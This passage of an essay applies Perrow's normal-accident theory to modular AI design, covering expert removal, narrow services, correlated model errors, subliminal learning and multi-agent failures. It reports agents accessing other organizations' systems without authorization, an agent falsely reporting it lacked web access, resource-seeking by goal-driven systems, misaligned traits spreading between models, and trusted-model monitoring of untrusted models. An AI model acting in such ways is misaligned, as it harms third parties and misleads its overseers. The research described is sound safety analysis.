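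Jin and colleagues also report that the removal lasts through further training. Qwen3.5's biology score rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% after the best competing method. But they did this training with the hazardous experts still attached and deleted them at the end. Anyone who downloads the public model will not have those experts, so new hazardous knowledge would have to go into the remaining parameters. The result shows that a developer can keep improving a model before release without undoing the removal, but it is much weaker evidence about what outsiders could do with the model afterwards.

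These experiments all test whether developers can remove a part and keep the rest working. They do not test Perrow's first benefit, that a failure in one module stays there. While an expert is attached, its output feeds into every later layer. The teams also had different reasons from Perrow's for using modules. They wanted to save memory, respect data owners' rights or prevent misuse.

### Services, teams and providers

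Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the best-known proposal to build AI from narrow services. Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do everything people expect of a general AI, including developing new services. No single agent with its own goals would be needed. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* reaches a similar conclusion from the example of ordinary software, where subroutines affect one another only through selected inputs and outputs.

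The main objection is economic. Delegation Risk Framework's *Relationship to Existing Approaches* points out that training a new system for each task has become less practical now that developers can adapt one large model to many tasks. Developers also face commercial pressure to turn passive tools into agents.

Shi and colleagues tested an arrangement similar to a set of narrow services, in which a classifier sent each question to a single specialist model. It scored about 40 on average across all the tests, against 47.8 for the experts combined in one network. On mathematics, the specialist alone scored 50.4, but the whole system scored 41.5 with one classifier and 21.5 with another, because questions often went to the wrong specialist. Specialization also made the models lose some of their earlier abilities. The programming specialist scored 30.0 on a general knowledge test, while the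 public model it was built from scored 57.0. Such a system depends heavily on the component that distributes the work, which is a weak point like the common interface in Langlois's example.

The Delegation Risk Framework takes customer demand for agents as given and proposes limiting what each agent in a team can do. Agents coordinate a set of narrow components, and smaller, trusted models check the output of larger, untrusted ones. These checks sit at the interfaces, where Perrow wanted safeguards. The design is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and it will work only if a small model can recognize harm in the work of a more capable one. Restricting each agent's information would add compartmentalization, but agents can still affect one another through shared files and tools.

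Independent providers come closest to the industry Perrow wanted. In his ideal structure, many producers buy from many suppliers and sell to many customers, so others can take over when one fails (p. 300). His model was northern Italy, where networks of firms, generally with fewer than 20 employees, led several high-tech industries. He ruled this structure out for nuclear power and the chemical industry, although he thought parts of their plants could be separated (p. 304).

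FlexOlmo is a partial design for such a market in AI, because each data owner could supply an expert and later withdraw it. But Shi and colleagues tested it with datasets that stood in for those of separate owners, so they showed that the parts fit together technically but not that competing companies would cooperate. All the experts were also built around the same public model, so the providers would share any flaws in it.

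### Other remedies drawn from Perrow

Several writers have applied Perrow's 1984 theory to AI without making modular design their main remedy. In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), Matthijs Maas argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque and tightly coupled to other systems, so errors can cascade before anyone detects them. He concluded that governments need precautionary policies and that organizations should deploy AI more carefully. His argument suggests that narrowness alone gives little protection, because a collection of simple services can still be a complex system.

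In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy combined Perrow's theory with the rival high reliability theory. They proposed that organizations examine the properties of the system around an AI application, such as its coupling, instead of looking for a single root cause after each accident. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues expected AI systems to become tightly coupled as they spread and began to interact directly, and thought a normal accident would eventually happen.

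*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, lists remedies that are closer to engineering, including limits on how far assistants are integrated with other systems, how autonomously they act and how fast. These limits fit Perrow's original theory well, since they reduce both complexity and coupling. They also avoid the hardest technical problem in the modular proposals, which is finding a clean place to divide a model. But they make assistants less useful, because much of an assistant's value comes from working quickly, across many systems, without supervision.

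## Which parts of the argument hold for AI

### Parts will fail

Parts of AI systems fail, as parts of power plants do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose usual browser tool was off. The agent reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages by running a script. When one agent made a false report like this, the others accepted it and stopped trying.

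Better components would not remove the danger. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. One of their examples is an older American model that helped decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. It used past healthcare spending to measure how ill people were. Black patients spend far less for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs even though no component had failed.

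### Catastrophe comes from interaction and spread

The second premise fits accidents among many connected AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models, their failures may coincide. They also describe routes to catastrophe that need no initial failure, such as a person misusing a system that works as intended. A single very capable model could do great harm in this way without failures spreading between components. Such a model would resemble Perrow's tank car of chlorine more than Three Mile Island, so the premise's point about concentration applies to it better than the point about interaction.

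The components Perrow described also had no aims. Oil seeped into a tanker's engine room because there happened to be a gap, whereas an agent pursuing a goal may try one route after another until it finds a gap. Sienicki and Sienicki write that, depending on its objective and surroundings, a system may choose actions that gain it resources or access because these help it finish its task. Shekkizhar and colleagues mention recent incidents in which agents accessed other organizations' systems without authorization while pursuing their tasks.

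The best reply is that a narrow module can do only a limited range of things, whatever its goal. A module that has no knowledge of viruses cannot help anyone make one. This is a good reply for a single module, but several harmless capabilities can be combined to do harm. For example, one module might find flaws in software, another write programs and another send messages. Each has ordinary uses, but together they could carry out an attack.

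*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents may fail in ways that its members do not, partly because each has only some of the information about the situation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Perrow asked engineers to test the interfaces as well as the modules, but twelve modules form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Restricting which modules may connect reduces those numbers, which is an advantage over integrated design, but a user can still copy one module's output into another by hand.

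A module's good record in one system may also be weak evidence that it will work well in another. Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner by citing its performance in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Kroll and colleagues also doubt that unforeseeable interactions cause most disasters. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards, but organizations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Perrow himself said much the same about Bhopal and Chernobyl. If AI disasters have similar causes, modular design would help mainly by making them smaller.

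### Boundaries limit spread

The third premise is weakest for base models, the trained models from which developers make several specialized models or agents. The earlier example had twelve components in three closed modules of four. Adding a base model is like adding a thirteenth component on which all the others depend. A change to any of the original twelve still reaches only the four components in its own module, which gives 48 marked cells, but a change to the thirteenth reaches all 13.

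| Arrangement | Marked cells | Propagation cost | Reach of the worst single fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three closed modules of four | 48 of 144 | 33% | 4 of 12 components |
| The same, plus one shared base model | 61 of 169 | 36% | 13 of 13 |
| The same, with a separate base model for each module | 63 of 225 | 28% | 5 of 15 |

Propagation cost, the average share of a system that a change to one part can affect, barely rises when the modules share a base model. But a fault in that base model can reach every module, so anyone who judged the design by its propagation cost would miss the risk.

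Giving each module its own base model restores the boundary but requires two more base models. The calculation for separate base models assumes that they do not share flaws. A few well-chosen separations can make a large difference in other networks too. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Insecurity of Networks* reports that researchers studying a blackout in Italy found they could protect the system by decoupling just four communications servers.

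Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared how 71 models on one public leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

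Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might mislead people as well. The same problem affects the team's simulation of a job market, in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with roughly 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random, but some of those left out were presumably unsuited to the job. The study shows that models are more alike than you would expect from their number, but not how much of the similarity is a shared flaw.

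Experiments with computer programs give a better test, since a program's output is either right or wrong. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. Coding agents wrote 48 versions, using different models and programming languages. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents' shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human programmers had also made coinciding mistakes. Taking the majority output of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

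Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using several base models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their failures were independent.

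The same is true of forecasts. If *k* equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between models, so by this formula three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper's own figure is 1.3). Choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's.

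Related models can also pass traits to each other in training. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. A "student" made from the same base model and trained on those lists then often named that animal as its favourite. The researchers also found that misaligned behaviour could spread through unrelated data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that transmission in its experiments required the teacher and student to share a base model or already behave alike.

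Later studies confirm the effect but differ on how robust it is. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it in a Qwen model and found almost none in a Ministral model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on. The effect also usually faded when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, differed between training and testing.

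In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did see transmission when they trained all parameters, including between unrelated models. Their models were tiny, mostly with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, with a median rise in those runs of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transmission therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but is much stronger with one.

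This matters for modular design only if developers train one module on another's output, because modules that only exchange messages while running do not change each other's parameters. Such training creates a link that no diagram of the finished system would show and that inspecting the data may not reveal.

Boundaries between modules can still contain some failures when the modules share a base model. A flaw in that model does harm only when some input triggers it, and a module without access to bank accounts cannot withdraw money from them, even if it has inherited the flaw. The premise holds for limits on what a module can access, but dividing one model's work among modules does not necessarily make their errors independent.

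### Interfaces can be specified and guarded

An interface between two conventional programs might accept a date and an amount of money. Agents mostly send each other ordinary language, which can contain almost anything, so it is much harder to specify what an interface between them may accept.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of agent teams built with seven software frameworks. The teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds. About 44% were system design failures, such as agents disobeying the task's instructions, 32% came from misunderstandings or poor coordination between agents, and 24% came from inadequate checking of the work. The interfaces between agents were therefore a large source of failures, but not the only one. The models dated from 2023 to 2025, so the failure rates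 are probably out of date.

Shekkizhar and colleagues used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and separated them more strictly. Each agent had its own container, documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by sending messages. This is close to Perrow's definition of a module. In more than 2,500 runs, the researchers found no agent that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. The separation protected each agent's files but did not stop false statements from passing between agents in messages. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose such failures, so the study does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

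Discussion among agents does not reliably correct errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that many of the problems arose after the agents first saw each other's answers. Some agents agreed too early or dropped a correct minority answer. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

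*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organizing agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and computing budget for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | How it works | Growth of errors | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | Agents work alone; a final step joins their results without comparing them | 17.2 | 58% |
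| Decentralized | All the agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 263% |
| Central | A coordinator divides the work and checks the results | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 5.1 | 515% |

The large growth figures are estimates, based on the agents' token use, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did. The growth of errors also didn't help predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

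The ranking still supports Perrow's view that the interfaces need guards. The independent agents could not affect one another, yet they had the worst result because nobody checked their work when it was combined. But the coordinator is also a common interface, like the one in Langlois's seven-part example, and its mistakes can reach every agent.

Developers can answer part of the objection by using ordinary code to check the interfaces. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules at each handoff, for example that every required field is present and that names match from one agent to the next. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) moves record-keeping, verification and the decision to stop out of the language model and into code. The paper argues that this removes the causes of two of Cemri and colleagues' three groups of failures, leaving the misunderstandings between agents. *Testing and Evaluation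 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends that testers also insert errors at the handoffs to see whether the system catches them.

These checks work best on structured data. Code can confirm that a report names a source, but it usually cannot determine whether the source supports the claim. A stricter interface is easier to guard, but it removes some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. The fourth premise therefore holds for tasks that developers can reduce to well-defined requests and results, but is doubtful for open-ended work.

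Lacking interfaces between modules does not necessarily make a single large model safer. Kroll and colleagues argue that treating such a model as one component hides the many components and human decisions inside it. These still interact, but testers cannot examine the interactions separately.

### The cost is bearable

Whether dividing work among agents helps or hurts depends mostly on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all their tests. But a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams did 2% to 15% worse on software repairs.

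Extra agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern continues, modular teams will become less attractive as models improve. But the study used models from 2025, and its software tests included only 20 problems for each combination.

Teams use more computation even when they perform well, as the table shows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. A design with dozens of narrow agents could therefore be expensive to run.

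Dividing the model itself can sacrifice less performance. Wang and colleagues' removable experts and Shilov and colleagues' reserved parameters reduced performance only slightly, though FlexOlmo's separately trained experts reduced it more. AI also makes the old safeguard of writing the same program several times much cheaper. Few companies could afford several teams to do this, but agents can now produce dozens of versions.

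There is much less evidence about who would pay for modular design. Kroll and colleagues observe that companies often see safety work as adding cost and delay. An AI company might also gain from integration, as Microsoft did, if customers find it hard to replace one part of its product. But agents from different companies have begun to communicate through common protocols, which makes it easier to combine products. None of this shows whether the market rewards integration overall. The drawbacks of modular design look bearable for work that divides naturally, but for long chains of dependent steps a company would have to accept a large loss of performance that its competitors might avoid.

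### When the argument favours not building a system

Perrow argued that if nobody can make a hazardous system modular, society should do without it, as he said of existing nuclear plants. Applying this argument to a particular AI system would require evidence on several points, including whether the system is hazardous and whether it can be made modular.

Critics of AI would have to show a realistic path to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step: that the system has serious effects in the world, that these effects spread, and that attempts to intervene fail. They are concerned with human extinction and permanent collapse, whereas Perrow's threshold was hundreds of deaths.

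To argue that an AI system is prone to normal accidents, the critics would also have to show that it is both complex and tightly coupled where people use it. Perrow's tests for coupling include whether the work can wait and whether there is another way to do it. A model that drafts reports for people to read the next day is loosely coupled, however complex it is internally. The same model could be tightly coupled if it ran a power grid. The critics would not have to show this for deliberate misuse of a very capable model, because that danger comes from what the model can do.

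The critics would find it hardest to show that no modular design would work. One failed attempt doesn't prove this, since a second method may succeed, as it did when Jin and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Intern-S2. Some methods also work only if developers plan for them before training, so the critics would have to consider new designs as well as the existing model. Their case would be strongest if the useful ability and the dangerous one were the same, because then no boundary could separate them.

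For a model whose weights will be published, the decision also has to come before release. A government can close a nuclear plant that is already running, but a developer cannot recall copies of weights it has published.
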